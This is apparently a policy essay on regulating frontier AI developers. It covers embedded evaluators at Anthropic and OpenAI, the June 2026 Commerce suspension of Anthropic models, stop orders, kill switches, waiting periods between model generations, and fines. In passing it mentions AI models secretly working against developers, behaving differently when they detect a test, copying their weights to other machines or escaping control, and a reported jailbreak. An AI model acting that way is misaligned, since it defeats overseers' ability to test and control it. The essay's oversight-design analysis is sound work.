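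METR has not yet published much from this programme, but a separate project at Anthropic gives some idea of what to expect. The equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked there from 12 August to 29 October, studying how much AI was speeding up the company's research. They interviewed about 15 employees and examined internal data on benchmarks, training compute and staffing, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). For an earlier review, METR's evidence included a less redacted risk report and written answers to more than two dozen questions, according to its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*.

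The deeper access revealed details missing from Anthropic's public risk report. In that report, published in August, the company wrote that AI had less than doubled the speed of its research. The private version gave a central estimate of just below 2 times, which Anthropic thought was more likely too high than too low, though it considered a true figure above 2 plausible. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that METR calculated a figure of 1.97 from one of the indicators in the private report.

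METR concluded that Anthropic's public report "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring", according to Boston 25 News' *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with the company that catastrophic risks from its mid-July models were low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's own early-warning threshold. A reader with only the public version would have struggled to reach either conclusion.

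Outsiders can't properly check METR's work, though. METR disclosed in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that Anthropic had redacted more than half of the evidence METR found most informative. Readers would have good reason to want that evidence, because METR's result varied with how it analysed the benchmark scores. Its main estimate is that Anthropic is improving its models about twice as fast as it did before October 2025, but Bot Mutiny reports that the answer ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 times.

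Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to check. In a statement that ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) published in full, he defended them because the details are commercially sensitive and could give other companies "a roadmap" for going faster. This is a fair reason to keep the evidence from competitors, but a regulator could read it in confidence.

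Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, had warned about this problem in September. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026) argues that it is too early to talk of "verifying" companies' safety claims about loss of control, because the claims are too vague and nobody has settled methods for testing them. She wants outside investigators to work more like scientists and publish as much of their evidence as they can, so that other companies could copy good practices and independent researchers could tell a competent evaluator from an overly friendly one. METR's November report only partly met that standard.

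### Is METR independent enough?

Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that it is not, because METR is too close to the company, has too few staff, and Anthropic can revoke any authority it has. He wrote in September, before Anthropic announced the terms. He quotes METR's admission that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a shared research centre that also hosts some of those employees. He argues that an accountant with comparable ties to a client would probably have to withdraw.

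Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks* collected comments from security specialists, who disagreed about the announcement. John Strand of Black Hills Information Security called it the best news he had seen all week. Jacob Krell of Suzu Labs also welcomed it, but said that six people cannot audit a frontier lab and that the comparison with banks is unfavorable to Anthropic, because large banks get whole teams of examiners.

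A large team of examiners has a better chance of catching problems than a team of six, but it can still fail. The OCC had about 65 examiners at JPMorgan Chase in 2012, when traders in the bank's London office lost more than $6 billion. A Senate inquiry found that the bank had left information out of its reports to the OCC, and that the OCC had not followed up on the breaches of risk limits that the reports did disclose.

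A statute could give examiners an authority that the company cannot revoke, and more money would pay for more examiners. Their social ties to the industry will be harder to remove. Few people understand frontier models well enough to examine them, and a regulator that excluded everyone with friends in the industry would have almost nobody to hire. In November, Singer, Ziosi and colleagues advised California in a report on implementing SB 53. Since working on it, one contributor has moved to Anthropic, another to OpenAI and a third to the state office that receives developers' incident reports. There is nothing improper about these moves.

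### OpenAI's narrower version

Altman promised in September to match Anthropic's commitment to embedded evaluators, and on 16 November OpenAI signed agreements with four organisations. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, thezvi thinks OpenAI chose good organisations but has not kept the promise. The evaluators have no access to Slack, where employees talk to one another, and OpenAI limits who they may speak to.

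Each organisation also has a narrow task. Apollo Research will have six people at OpenAI for four months to assess whether models could secretly work against their developers. METR will examine misbehaviour in a single large training run, although it had proposed a broader survey. Transluce has six weeks to study OpenAI's alignment tests and may not publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. Goodfire will study what happens inside models during training, mainly for OpenAI's researchers. None will check whether OpenAI follows its safety commitments.

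Apollo's publication terms are fairly good in one respect, since OpenAI may not demand a redaction just because a finding is unfavourable. But Apollo may publish what it learns from employees only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If an engineer mentioned that a team had skipped a test, Apollo would need a log or OpenAI's confirmation to publish this. It could at least disclose that OpenAI had refused to confirm something.

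Mikita Balesni, one of three safety researchers whom OpenAI recently fired, says he watched outside evaluators negotiate for small improvements in access. He says he asked colleagues why the evaluators had to negotiate, given Altman's promise, and nobody had a good answer. The three may have a grievance against OpenAI, but the terms of access support their complaint.

| Who inspects | What they can see | When | Who pays | Who sees the findings | What follows |
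|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CAISI and the UK institute | Models that the company offers for testing | Usually before release | Taxpayers | The company; sometimes a public summary | The company decides |
| EU AI Office | Documents, then the model and its source code | During an investigation | Taxpayers | The Commission and the provider | The Commission can require changes or impose fines |
| Illinois auditor | Unredacted documents | Every year from 2028 | The developer | The developer; the state, with redactions; the public, under the Act's publication rules | The attorney general can sue |
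| METR at Anthropic | Most internal systems, but not model architecture | Continuously | METR's donors | The public, with redactions | Public pressure |
| Bank examiners | All of the bank's records | Continuously | Banks, through the OCC | The bank and its regulators | The OCC can order corrections |
| Nuclear resident inspectors | The plant, its records and its staff | Continuously | Plants, through the NRC | Mostly the public | The NRC can order corrections or a shutdown |

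### Government staff or private evaluators

Khan compares the private assessors in OpenAI's blueprint with those in FedRAMP, the programme that checks the security of cloud services for federal agencies. FedRAMP uses accredited private firms because there are too many products for officials to assess themselves. That reason mostly doesn't apply to frontier AI, which has about five developers. If each released four new models a year, there would be 20 to test.

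Khan also argues that government assessment could start sooner, because nobody would have to certify a new profession first. The evaluators would not depend on fees from the companies they judged, and they could work close to the classified information that tests for weapons risks may require. She accepts that the workload could grow as companies make more versions and use more models internally, and she thinks a mixed system would be reasonable.

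Officials still lack much of what they would need, including access to the models and methods for testing them. Khan warns that getting security clearances and sharing secrets between agencies may be harder than gathering the intelligence. She also objects to CAISI developing its methods jointly with the companies, because the result could be an industry standard with a government label. She would let companies give advice, but wants the methods published and officials to make the final decision.

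One argument for private evaluators is that METR and Apollo already have people who understand frontier AI systems, while Lorica (2026), in *Previewing the Debate Over Frontier AI Regulation*, expects government agencies to struggle to recruit enough of them. A private organisation may also publish a result that the White House would prefer to keep quiet, which CAISI's staff might find difficult. And as long as there is no agreed way to test for loss of control, several groups using different methods will probably discover more than a single official laboratory would.

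For now it seems best to divide the work by risk. Government staff should run the tests for weapons and serious cyberattacks, because they can use classified information and protect it. For loss of control, the agency should pay several private groups to run the tests and require them to publish their methods.

### How inspections fail

Before the 2008 financial crisis, banks chose and paid the agencies that rated their mortgage securities. A bank could approach several agencies and use the one that offered the best rating. Moody's eventually downgraded 83% of the mortgage securities it had given its top rating in 2006. An AI company that chooses its own auditor could shop around in the same way. Auditors would also have only about five possible clients, so they would be reluctant to offend any of them.

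Lorica would prefer something closer to Underwriters Laboratories (UL), which has tested electrical products for more than a century. Manufacturers pay UL too, so the fee can't be the whole difference between UL and the credit rating agencies. UL tests products against a published standard, and another laboratory can repeat the test, which makes leniency easier to expose. A credit rating was an opinion about whether thousands of people would repay their mortgages. Evaluating whether a model might escape its developer's control is still closer to forming that kind of opinion than to running a UL test.

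Khan mentions rotation and independent selection as the standard remedies. In 2010 the US Senate voted for a board that would choose which credit rating agency rated a security, so that banks could no longer shop around for a favorable rating. The final law left the decision to the Securities and Exchange Commission after a study, and the Commission never set up such a system. A drafter who wants independent selection should therefore put it in the statute rather than ask an agency to consider it.

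A financial tie can also develop after an evaluator starts work. OpenAI reportedly considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion, and Goodfire turned it down, according to thezvi. Goodfire's refusal is reassuring, but another evaluator might soften a report in the hope of such an offer. The statute should forbid a developer from buying, or discussing buying, any organisation that has evaluated it in the past two years.

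An honest auditor can still miss a danger by checking only paperwork. The Illinois auditor in the earlier example could confirm that a company had made all 100 attempts but fail to notice that the company's testers had given the model poor tools. To catch this, the law could require the auditor to choose a few of the developer's tests and rerun them on the model.

Inspectors need access to unreleased models as well as released ones. The systems behind the acceleration that METR described were unreleased and had codenames such as Model 2 and Model 3, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* An inspector who could test only what customers use would have missed them. Inspectors also need records of how a model behaves in ordinary use, because some models behave differently when they detect a test.

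### An inspection clause

The following text combines the bank and nuclear arrangements with the better parts of METR's terms.

1. The agency assigns examiners to each covered developer. They may be its own staff or private evaluators from a public register. The developer may object only to a conflict of interest.
2. Covered developers pay a levy to the agency, and the agency pays the examiners.
3. Examiners have at least the same access as the developer's own risk-assessment staff to systems, records, employees and models, including models in training or internal use.
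4. The developer may not punish an employee for speaking to an examiner, or train a model on the examiners' tests.
5. An examiner who finds an imminent catastrophic risk, or a materially false or misleading public statement about risk, must tell the agency within 72 hours.
6. The agency publishes the findings every six months. It decides what to redact, and the developer may ask a court to review that decision before publication.
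7. A developer may contest a demand for access before a judge within five working days, but it may not end the examination.
8. No examiner may stay at one developer for more than four years.

Clause 5 includes the word "misleading" because Anthropic's August statement was arguably true. A central estimate just below 2 is still below 2, so a ban on false statements alone would not have covered it.

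Companies will probably resist clause 3 the most. It would show examiners the model architecture, which Anthropic withholds from METR, and an examiner who later joined a competitor could take that knowledge with them. Federal law already makes it a crime for government employees to disclose without authorisation trade secrets they learn in their work. Congress would need to extend that law to private evaluators and bar all examiners from working for a covered developer for two years after they leave.

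## Who can stop a model, and on what grounds

An examiner's warning about an imminent danger achieves little unless someone at the agency has the power to stop the model. Anyone drafting that power has to settle six points.

1. Which act can the official stop: training, use inside the company, release or continued sale?
2. Who decides, an agency or a judge?
3. What evidence does the decider need?
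4. How long does the decider have?
5. What happens if the time runs out without a decision?
6. Where can the company appeal, and does the order stay in force in the meantime?

Some orders to stop a model are more disruptive than others. Developers regularly save copies of a partly trained model, so they can pause training, use most of the chips for other work and resume later. Blocking a release delays revenue. Withdrawing a model already on sale also disrupts customers who did nothing wrong, which is a reason to require stronger evidence before ordering it or to give customers such as hospitals a few days to switch. Halting internal use doesn't inconvenience the public, but officials would need examiners inside the company to know whether staff had complied.

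No federal statute gives an official a power designed to stop AI models. In September, Senator Chris Van Hollen wrote that if OpenAI could not guarantee safety and effectively monitor GPT-6 Astra, the model "should be removed from public use NOW", according to The Tribune's *It doesn't go nearly far enough* (2026). It is not obvious which official could have removed it. The Commerce Department had nonetheless taken two of Anthropic's models off the market in June.

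### The suspension of June 2026

On 12 June Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick signed a letter requiring a licence before any foreign national, even an Anthropic employee working in the United States, could have access to Anthropic's newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic had widely released Fable, a limited version of Mythos, that week. Only selected customers could use Mythos itself, because of its cyber abilities. Anthropic said it could not block only foreign nationals at short notice, so it switched both models off for everyone. An Associated Press report, carried in Broadband Breakfast's *Anthropic Said Friday it Took Its Latest AI Models Offline* (2026), called the licence requirement the government's "most significant step to date" to restrict access to advanced models.

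The government did not publish its reasons. According to press reports, an American company had told senior officials that researchers had found a way past the models' safeguards, which would let users find unknown software flaws and write code to exploit them. Anthropic considered this a narrow potential jailbreak. It said the US government and the UK's institute had tested Fable 5 before launch and that no tester had found a broad way around the safeguards, according to Digital Watch's *Anthropic forced to disable Fable 5 after US directive*.

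Lutnick used an "is-informed" letter, which the department sends privately to tell a company that a particular export needs a licence. The department often sends such letters to chip companies about particular customers in China. Lutnick's letter cited two powers. One, in the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, allows interim controls on emerging technologies that are essential to national security. The other is a regulation on items that might reach military-intelligence users in countries such as China and Russia. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* (2026), written three days after the order, had to infer the legal basis from press reports and suggested different powers, those over exports linked to weapons of mass destruction.

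*Commerce Department Extends Export Controls To Advanced AI Models* (Mondaq, 2026), by the law firm Mayer Brown, describes the use of both powers as unprecedented. The Commerce Department had apparently never before treated an AI model itself, rather than its weights or source code, as controlled technology. It also treated remote use of a model as an export, although its advisory opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014 had taken the opposite view of cloud software. A bill to give it power over remote access was still pending in Congress. No one had previously used a regulation about particular countries to restrict all foreigners.

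The suspension ended in stages. On 26 June Lutnick allowed certain trusted partners, and Anthropic's own foreign employees, to use Mythos 5. On 30 June, 18 days after imposing the licence requirement, he withdrew it for both models (Cyber Security News, *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, 2026). Lutnick wrote that his department had worked with Anthropic to "analyze and approve Fable 5" (Gokkoyun, *US lifts export controls on Anthropic's Fable, Mythos AI models*, 2026), although no statute required the model to have his approval.

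The order shows that the government can act quickly. Anthropic shut the models down the same day, and if the danger was serious, losing them for 18 days did little harm by comparison. But export law was a poor fit for the problem. It covered only foreigners, so a company able to check its users' citizenship could have kept selling the models to Americans, including American criminals. It also did not stop Anthropic's American staff from using the models or training better ones.

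The order also had no end date and was to stay in force until the department replaced it, according to HEAL Security's *U.S. Commerce Dept Imposes Export Controls on Anthropic’s Claude Mythos 5*. An appeal would have been difficult, because the 2018 Act exempts most export decisions from the ordinary law on judicial review of agencies. A challenger generally has to argue that the department exceeded its powers or violated the Constitution. One customer, a legal technology company with employees in Canada, sued partly on the ground that the department had exceeded its powers.

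On 26 June, the day Lutnick eased the order, another developer initially released its new models only to a small group of partners, at the government's request. The developer called this a short-term step while it worked with the administration on a "repeatable process". Anthropic said the government should be able to block unsafe deployments, but through a statutory process that is "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts". An analysis in Just Security suggested that without wider safety rules, the department might have no alternative to more private orders of this kind.

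### How the designs differ

A dash in the table means that the text, or the available account of it, gives no answer.

| Design | What can be stopped | Who decides | Evidence | Time limit | If no decision comes | Appeal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| June 2026 export order | Foreigners' access; in practice, everyone's | Commerce Secretary | Unpublished | None | Suspension continues | Lawsuit on narrow grounds |
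| OpenAI's blueprint | Nothing | The developer, after CAISI's evaluation | – | A period set by statute | Developer may release | Not needed |
| Anthropic's draft bill | Release or use | Federal judge in Washington, if Commerce asks | Near-term risk of over 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, from three listed causes | – | Model stays available | Ordinary court appeal |
| Amodei's principles | Training, internal use and release | Regulators | "Unacceptable risk", or safeguards too weak for the model's capability | – | – | – |
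| FRONTIER Act emergency order | Model's availability or use | Commerce Secretary | "Present or impending" catastrophic risk | – | – | Court, against a final order |
| SAFE AI Act outline | Dangerous models | – | "Serious and immediate danger" | – | – | Promises due process |
| EU AI Act | Sale in Europe | European Commission | Violation of the Act, or serious concern about systemic risk | None | Model stays on sale | EU courts |
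| AI Kill Switch Act | Operation of an AI system | – | – | – | – | – |
| Sanders and Casar ban | Superintelligence permanently; advanced development temporarily | Congress, in the bill | None about a particular model | Until federal rules exist | Pause continues | – |

Under OpenAI's blueprint, CAISI could only recommend changes, so the plan relies on publicity. Khan thinks this would work for most risks but not for the worst ones, because neither disclosure nor a later lawsuit can undo a catastrophe. She acknowledges the design's legitimate aim of preventing a single government censor from deciding what companies may release.

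Under Article 93 of the EU AI Act, the Commission can ask a provider to comply with the Act, to reduce a systemic risk if an evaluation has raised a serious concern about it, or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. The Act calls these measures requests, but the Commission can fine a provider that refuses. Before the Commission makes a request, the AI Office can open talks with the provider. If the provider offers adequate safeguards, the Commission can make that offer binding. These measures don't apply to a model that a company keeps out of the EU.

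American drafters should copy the measures that stop short of a shutdown. An agency that can only shut a model down may hesitate when the evidence is incomplete or when the model has hundreds of millions of users. An order to fix a fault within ten days, or to limit a model to vetted customers, is easier to justify. Lutnick's letter of 26 June was roughly an order of the second kind, although it came two weeks after he had restricted everyone's access. The SAFE AI Act announcement from Rep. Sara Jacobs's office promises "targeted emergency authority", and the Act's sponsors could add these measures while they write the text.

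### When the regulator is late

Under OpenAI's blueprint, a developer could release its model if CAISI missed the deadline. Khan suggests a limited extension instead of this automatic permission.

Other American regulators already have several rules for what happens when they miss a deadline. A drug company that wants to begin a human trial sends its plan to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) and may start after 30 days unless the FDA objects. To sell the drug, the company needs the FDA's approval, however late the decision comes. Companies planning a large merger notify the government and usually wait 30 days. If officials ask for more information, the wait lasts until 30 days after the companies supply it. Officials who still object then have to go to court.

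If a model is approved automatically when the agency doesn't answer in time, developers have a reason to submit several models at once, or to submit late and incomplete files. The merger rule partly avoids this because the extended period does not start until the information arrives. If the model is refused automatically instead, a president who disliked a company could block its model by leaving the agency understaffed or telling it not to answer.

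A sensible default would depend on what the tests have already shown. If after 30 days the agency has found no dangerous capability but has not finished a minor test, the developer should be able to release the model, perhaps after one short extension. If the agency has found that the model can take over a simulated company network, the model should stay unreleased until somebody has checked the safeguards. The developer could ask a judge to intervene if the agency kept delaying, so the agency could not block a release indefinitely by failing to decide.

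### Agency orders and court orders

The US Department of Labor has two systems for stopping dangerous work. A federal mine inspector who finds an imminent danger can immediately order miners out of the affected area, and the operator can contest the order afterwards. In an ordinary workplace, a federal inspector can warn the workers and urge the employer to remove the danger, but the department has to ask a judge to order a halt. Anthropic's draft bill follows the workplace system.

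AI safety advocates complained that Anthropic's leaked bill would make a dangerous model harder to stop, and Anthropic said it would revise the bill (Stanciuc, 2026, *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*). The advocates have a point even compared with existing law, under which Lutnick could act in June with just a signature. Under the draft, as Baker Botts describes it, he would first have to persuade a judge.

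Going to court need not take long, because a federal judge can issue a temporary order within hours, without hearing from the company if the danger is urgent enough. The order can last up to 14 days before the judge must consider extending it. Requiring a judge's order also protects a company from a politically motivated shutdown, and Anthropic had good reason to want that protection after June. The greater problem with the draft is that a judge cannot act until the Commerce Department asks. If the president told the department not to file a case, nobody else in the federal government could file one under the draft.

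The evidence clause also has to separate how likely the catastrophe must be from how sure the judge must be that the model poses that level of risk. Suppose tests suggest a 5% chance that a model will enable a $20 billion cyberattack within three months. A judge who has to find that the attack will probably happen would refuse to stop the model. If the statute sets the required risk at 5%, the judge only has to find that the risk is probably at least that high, and could issue the order. Baker Botts' summary of Anthropic's draft gives no probability for "foreseeable, near-term risk", so Congress should add one or let the agency set it by rule.

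The best arrangement is probably an agency order that takes effect immediately and expires after 14 days unless a judge extends it. Under this rule, the department would have had to present its evidence in court by 26 June. The judge could have read classified material in private, and Anthropic could have responded to as much of the evidence as security allowed.

### Kill switches and bans

The AI Kill Switch Act would deal with the problem that a legal order has no effect if the company cannot carry it out. Rep. Ted Lieu raised the same problem in September when he asked Dario Amodei to certify that Anthropic could turn off its models and agents "now and in the future", according to The Tribune.

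Anthropic showed in June that a developer can cut off its customers within a day. Stopping an agent is harder if it has obtained passwords to other companies' computers or copied its model's weights there. A duty to maintain "a technical capability" should therefore list what the company must be able to do. For example, within an hour of an order, it would have to end all running sessions, cancel the passwords and keys its agents hold, and disconnect the machines that store the weights. It would practise this every three months in front of an examiner. The company still could not recall weights that others had already downloaded, so the duty to prevent theft or publication would have to come first.

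Senator Bernie Sanders and Rep. Greg Casar want Congress to decide in advance. Their Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, introduced in September, would permanently ban AI that surpasses human intellectual capabilities and pause advanced AI development until comprehensive federal regulations are in place, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* (2026). If officials never wrote the regulations, the pause would continue, whereas OpenAI's blueprint would let companies proceed. A ban would also give officials fewer chances to favour one company, because they wouldn't be deciding model by model.

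The pause still needs a test that a developer can apply before training. A drafter would have to specify whether a model must surpass an average person or the best expert, and whether it must do so in one field or nearly all. Casar describes the target as AI that is "too powerful for humans to control", which is a separate question from how capable it is. A model that outperforms every mathematician might still shut down when told to, and a less capable one might escape. Applying the pause to all training above a set amount of compute would avoid this difficulty but stop far more harmless work.

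Amodei rejects a pause as "both infeasible and undesirable". He says authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first, that AI will bring great benefits, and that companies can build it safely. He says Anthropic would stop if it came to believe otherwise. thezvi finds no explanation of why Amodei believes AI can be built safely, or how he would recognise that he was wrong. He also wants Amodei to say whether he would support an indefinite pause that included every relevant country, since the answer would show how much of his objection is about China.

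### A waiting period between generations

Amodei proposes a wait of 60 to 90 days, instead of a pause, before a much more capable model may help build later ones. Safety work would be exempt, according to Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera*. Amodei compares the wait to a control rod, which slows the chain reaction in a nuclear reactor. The wait would give people time to study the new model before it influenced its successor.

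Anthropic's own version of the delay lasts 14 days from the end of training. Amodei said the company might lengthen it, and that even a short delay would keep a new model from immediately starting work on the next generation, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI improving*.

If each model helps build its successor, and all the other work on a generation takes *t* days, a wait of *w* days gives

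generations a year = 365 / (*w* + *t*).

Setting *t* to zero gives the absolute maximum for each waiting period.

| Other work on each generation | No wait | 14-day wait | 60-day wait | 90-day wait |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | No limit | 26 | 6 | 4 |
| 30 days | 12.2 | 8.3 | 4.1 | 3.0 |
| 120 days | 3.0 | 2.7 | 2.0 | 1.7 |

When the other work takes 120 days, Anthropic's 14-day wait reduces the pace by about 10%. If automation cut that work to 30 days, the same wait would reduce the pace by about a third, and a 60-day wait would reduce it by two-thirds. The control rod comparison is fairly good because the wait has little effect now but a larger one as AI takes over more of the research.

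The wait limits how often a new model can contribute to the next one, but not how much better each model is. During the wait, staff could continue the research with older models. If only a large advance triggered the wait, a company could avoid it by dividing one large advance into five small ones. The agency should therefore compare each new model with the last model that completed a wait, not with the company's previous model.

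### Is 60 days enough?

Andrew Yoon, head of research at the nonprofit CivAI, called the proposed waiting periods "too fast". Common Dreams quotes him as saying that nothing Amodei proposes would stop AI progress from "dramatically accelerating". The table partly supports him. A company that now needs 120 days of work for each model generation produces three a year with no wait. If the work fell to 30 days, it could produce about four a year even with a 60-day wait, so progress could still speed up. An agency could prevent this by extending the wait or by blocking a model whose safeguards had not kept up with its capability.

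Westover's proposed six-month minimum age for models used in AI research would allow at most two generations a year. The right length also depends on what people can learn in that time. METR's study of research acceleration at Anthropic took 78 days. Examiners could probably do a similar study within 90 days, but 14 days would hardly be enough to interview the staff.

Full recursive self-improvement (RSI) is easy enough to define, despite the complaint that nobody can define RSI. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* uses the term for systems that can fully build their own successors. But a ban on full RSI would be easy to evade, because a company could keep one employee to approve each step. A ban on all self-improving AI, which Rep. Ro Khanna wants, might prohibit what companies already do every day. For example, Claude writes more than 80% of the code that Anthropic adds to its systems,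 according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026).

The waiting period mostly avoids this problem because an examiner would not need to measure RSI, only to check the date training ended and the records of who used the new model for what. However, the agency would still have to define what counts as a new generation. Freedom Bunker reports that Google released four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and 18 November, and these could count as anywhere from one to four generations.

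The safety exemption would also need limits. If a new model devised a better method for supervising training, the same method might make the next model more capable. The statute could let examiners inspect exempt projects and forbid the company to use results from those projects to train a more capable model until the wait was over. This would delay some useful safety techniques by a few weeks, which seems acceptable.

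### Would China gain?

President Trump opposes strict rules, arguing that China could close the gap, according to InfoCom. Amodei thinks American companies are rarely more than six to twelve months ahead of Chinese ones, Freedom Bunker reports. If each generation takes 120 days of work, three generations would take 360 days. A 60-day wait for each generation would raise the total to 540 days, and the extra 180 days would use up about all of a six-month lead.

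This calculation exaggerates the loss, because people and older models could keep working during the wait. Still, the objection is reasonable. Amodei's answer is to slow China too. He wants the United States to block shipments of chips and chipmaking equipment, cut off China's remote access to data centres, and protect model weights and algorithmic secrets from theft. Thezvi thinks America's lead is larger than Amodei suggests and that the country has time for reasonable precautions.

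Congress could pass the waiting period without the export controls, or the controls could fail. In either case, the law could let the agency shorten the wait if it found that a foreign developer had caught up. Every American company would then have an incentive to exaggerate foreign progress, so the agency should base such a finding on its own tests or intelligence. An agreement with China would be better, but Amodei's September call for slower development was poorly received there. Alberto reports in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that the *Global Times*, a Chinese state newspaper, described the call as an attempt to curb China's AI development.

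### Approval first, or proof of danger first

Regulation can keep a model off the market until the developer shows that it is safe, or allow its release until the government shows that it is dangerous. The main argument for requiring approval before release is that the developer has most of the evidence. If the government has to prove danger, the developer benefits from uncertainty, including from tests that nobody has run. Requiring approval also lets the government act before any harm occurs, whereas a court order may come after somebody has used the model to write a computer worm.

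Brivael Le Pogam, co-founder of the AI video startup Argil, objects that Amodei writes at length about aligning AI but not about aligning the officials who could stop it. He also expects the large companies to write rules that keep others out. Amodei has considered political abuse more than this suggests, since his June essay called for guards against favouritism and arbitrary decisions, according to The Context's *Dario Rewrites the AI Policy Debate Around 'the Exponential'* (2026). But Le Pogam is right that requiring approval gives officials the power to withhold it. The June suspension shows that the danger also exists without an approval system, because an administration can use another law in private.

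Amodei modeled the June proposal on aviation regulation, which shows why approval alone would be inadequate. The Federal Aviation Administration certified the Boeing 737 MAX in 2017 and grounded it in March 2019, after two of the planes crashed within five months, killing 346 people. An AI regulator would likewise need the power to withdraw a model it had approved, especially since users may find new ways around the model's safeguards after release.

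Waiting for proof of danger delays fewer harmless models and makes sense when harm would be limited and reversible. Anthropic's draft applies this approach to harms that would be neither limited nor reversible. Under the draft, the government could act before a catastrophe happened, but it would have to infer the risk of one from tests and smaller incidents. Baker Botts notes that none of the incidents the leading AI companies recently disclosed caused $1 billion in damage or widespread deaths. Those incidents might still be good evidence of a dangerous fault, and a statute should allow an agency to order repairs without calling the fault an imminent catastrophe.

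Requiring approval is most justified for cyberattacks and biological weapons, where usable tests exist. A model below the threshold could go on sale after a short review, while one above it would need its safeguards approved first. For loss of control, an agency that required full proof of safety for every model today might approve none. Unless tests showed that a model could defeat its developer's precautions, the agency would do better to rely on the waiting period and emergency orders.

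### A stop clause

The following text would create those powers for the Office of AI Security proposed earlier.

1. The Office may order a developer to correct a fault, limit who can use a model, or stop its training, internal use, release or sale. It must choose the least restrictive order that would deal with the danger.
2. The Office may issue such an order if the evidence shows a material risk of catastrophic harm, or if the developer lacks a safeguard that this Act requires. It must define "material" as a probability or a test result wherever it can.
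3. An order takes effect immediately and expires after 14 days. A federal judge may extend it for up to 90 days at a time if the government shows that the grounds for it probably exist.
4. The Office has 30 days from receiving a complete test report to review a new model. It may extend the review once, by 30 days, with written reasons.
5. If the Office misses the deadline, the developer may release a model that no test has placed above a danger threshold. Any other model needs the approval of the Office or a judge.
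6. A developer may not use a substantially more capable model to advance another frontier model until 60 days after giving examiners access to the finished version. The Office may extend this to 180 days. Safety research is exempt if examiners can inspect it.
7. The Office must publish its reasons for an order within three working days, with redactions only for security or trade secrets.
8. No federal official may use another law to restrict a model because of a danger that this Act covers.
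9. If the Office does not act, a state attorney general may ask the same court for an order on the same evidence.

Clause 8 would close the route that the Commerce Department used in June, so Congress should not let it take effect until the Office is ready to issue orders. Clause 9 would probably attract the most opposition, because companies would fear orders from 50 states. Sending every case to one federal court would prevent contradictory rulings and still allow a dangerous model to be stopped if a president had told the Office to leave its developer alone.

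## Fines and liability

A developer is more likely to obey a stop order or report an embarrassing incident if the penalty for failing to do so is larger. The penalties under the state laws are small. California's SB 53 allows a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation, depending on severity, and only the attorney general can sue for it. The penalty clause, in Public.Law's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.15*, covers four breaches by large developers: failing to publish or send a required document, making a prohibited false or misleading statement, failing to report an incident, and failing to follow the company's own safety framework. A research laboratory with little revenue must also report incidents, but the clause sets no penalty if it doesn't.

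New York's attorney general will be able to seek up to $1 million for a first violation and up to $3 million for each later one. Illinois also relies on its attorney general for enforcement.

In the EU, the European Commission imposes the fines itself. Under Article 101 of the AI Act, it can fine the provider of a general-purpose model up to 3% of its worldwide turnover in the previous financial year or €15 million, whichever is higher. It can do so if the provider intentionally or negligently broke its duties under the Act, gave the Commission misleading information, refused access to a model, or ignored a request to restrict one. The EU's Court of Justice can cancel, reduce or increase the fine.

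As of early December 2026, neither California nor the Commission appears to have announced a fine under these rules, and the New York and Illinois laws are not yet in force.

### How large the fines are

Anthropic said in May 2026 that its revenue was running at $47 billion a year, which is about $89,000 a minute. The table shows how long Anthropic, and a company that has just reached the states' $500 million threshold, would take to bring in revenue equal to each maximum fine.

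| Maximum fine | At $47 billion a year | At $500 million a year |
|---|---|---|
| $1 million (California; New York, first violation) | 11 minutes | 18 hours |
| $3 million (New York, later violations) | 34 minutes | 2 days |
| 3% of turnover or €15 million (EU) | 11 days, or $1.4 billion | 11 days or slightly more |

The EU figure for Anthropic assumes a full year at the May rate. A fast-growing company would owe less in practice, because the Commission uses the previous year's turnover.

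SB 53's maximum fine was $10 million until the legislature cut it, according to the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee. Even $10 million would have been less than two hours of Anthropic's revenue.

The company's gain from breaking a rule is a better guide than its revenue to whether a fine will deter it. Suppose a company has promised in its safety framework to run a test that would delay a new model by a week, and the model would bring in 5% of the company's $47 billion annual revenue. Skipping the test brings in about $45 million sooner. If a third of that is profit, and the delay would have lost those sales permanently, the company gains $15 million. With an even chance of getting caught, the expected fine in California is $500,000, one-thirtieth of the gain.

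Besides the fine, a court judgment would embarrass the company and help anyone suing it for damages. Prosecutors could also count several violations, but the penalty clause doesn't specify how to count them. A company that skipped the same test on 20 models could argue that it had broken only one promise. A statute should settle this, for instance by treating each model, or each day of a continuing breach, as a separate violation.

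California's vetoed SB 1047 would have tied fines to the cost of the computing power used to train a model. A first violation that caused serious harm or an imminent threat to public safety could have brought a fine of up to 10% of that cost, and later violations up to 30%. On a $1 billion training run, the first fine could have reached $100 million. Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote both SB 1047 and SB 53, said that SB 53 focuses on transparency rather than liability, Fortune (2025) reported.

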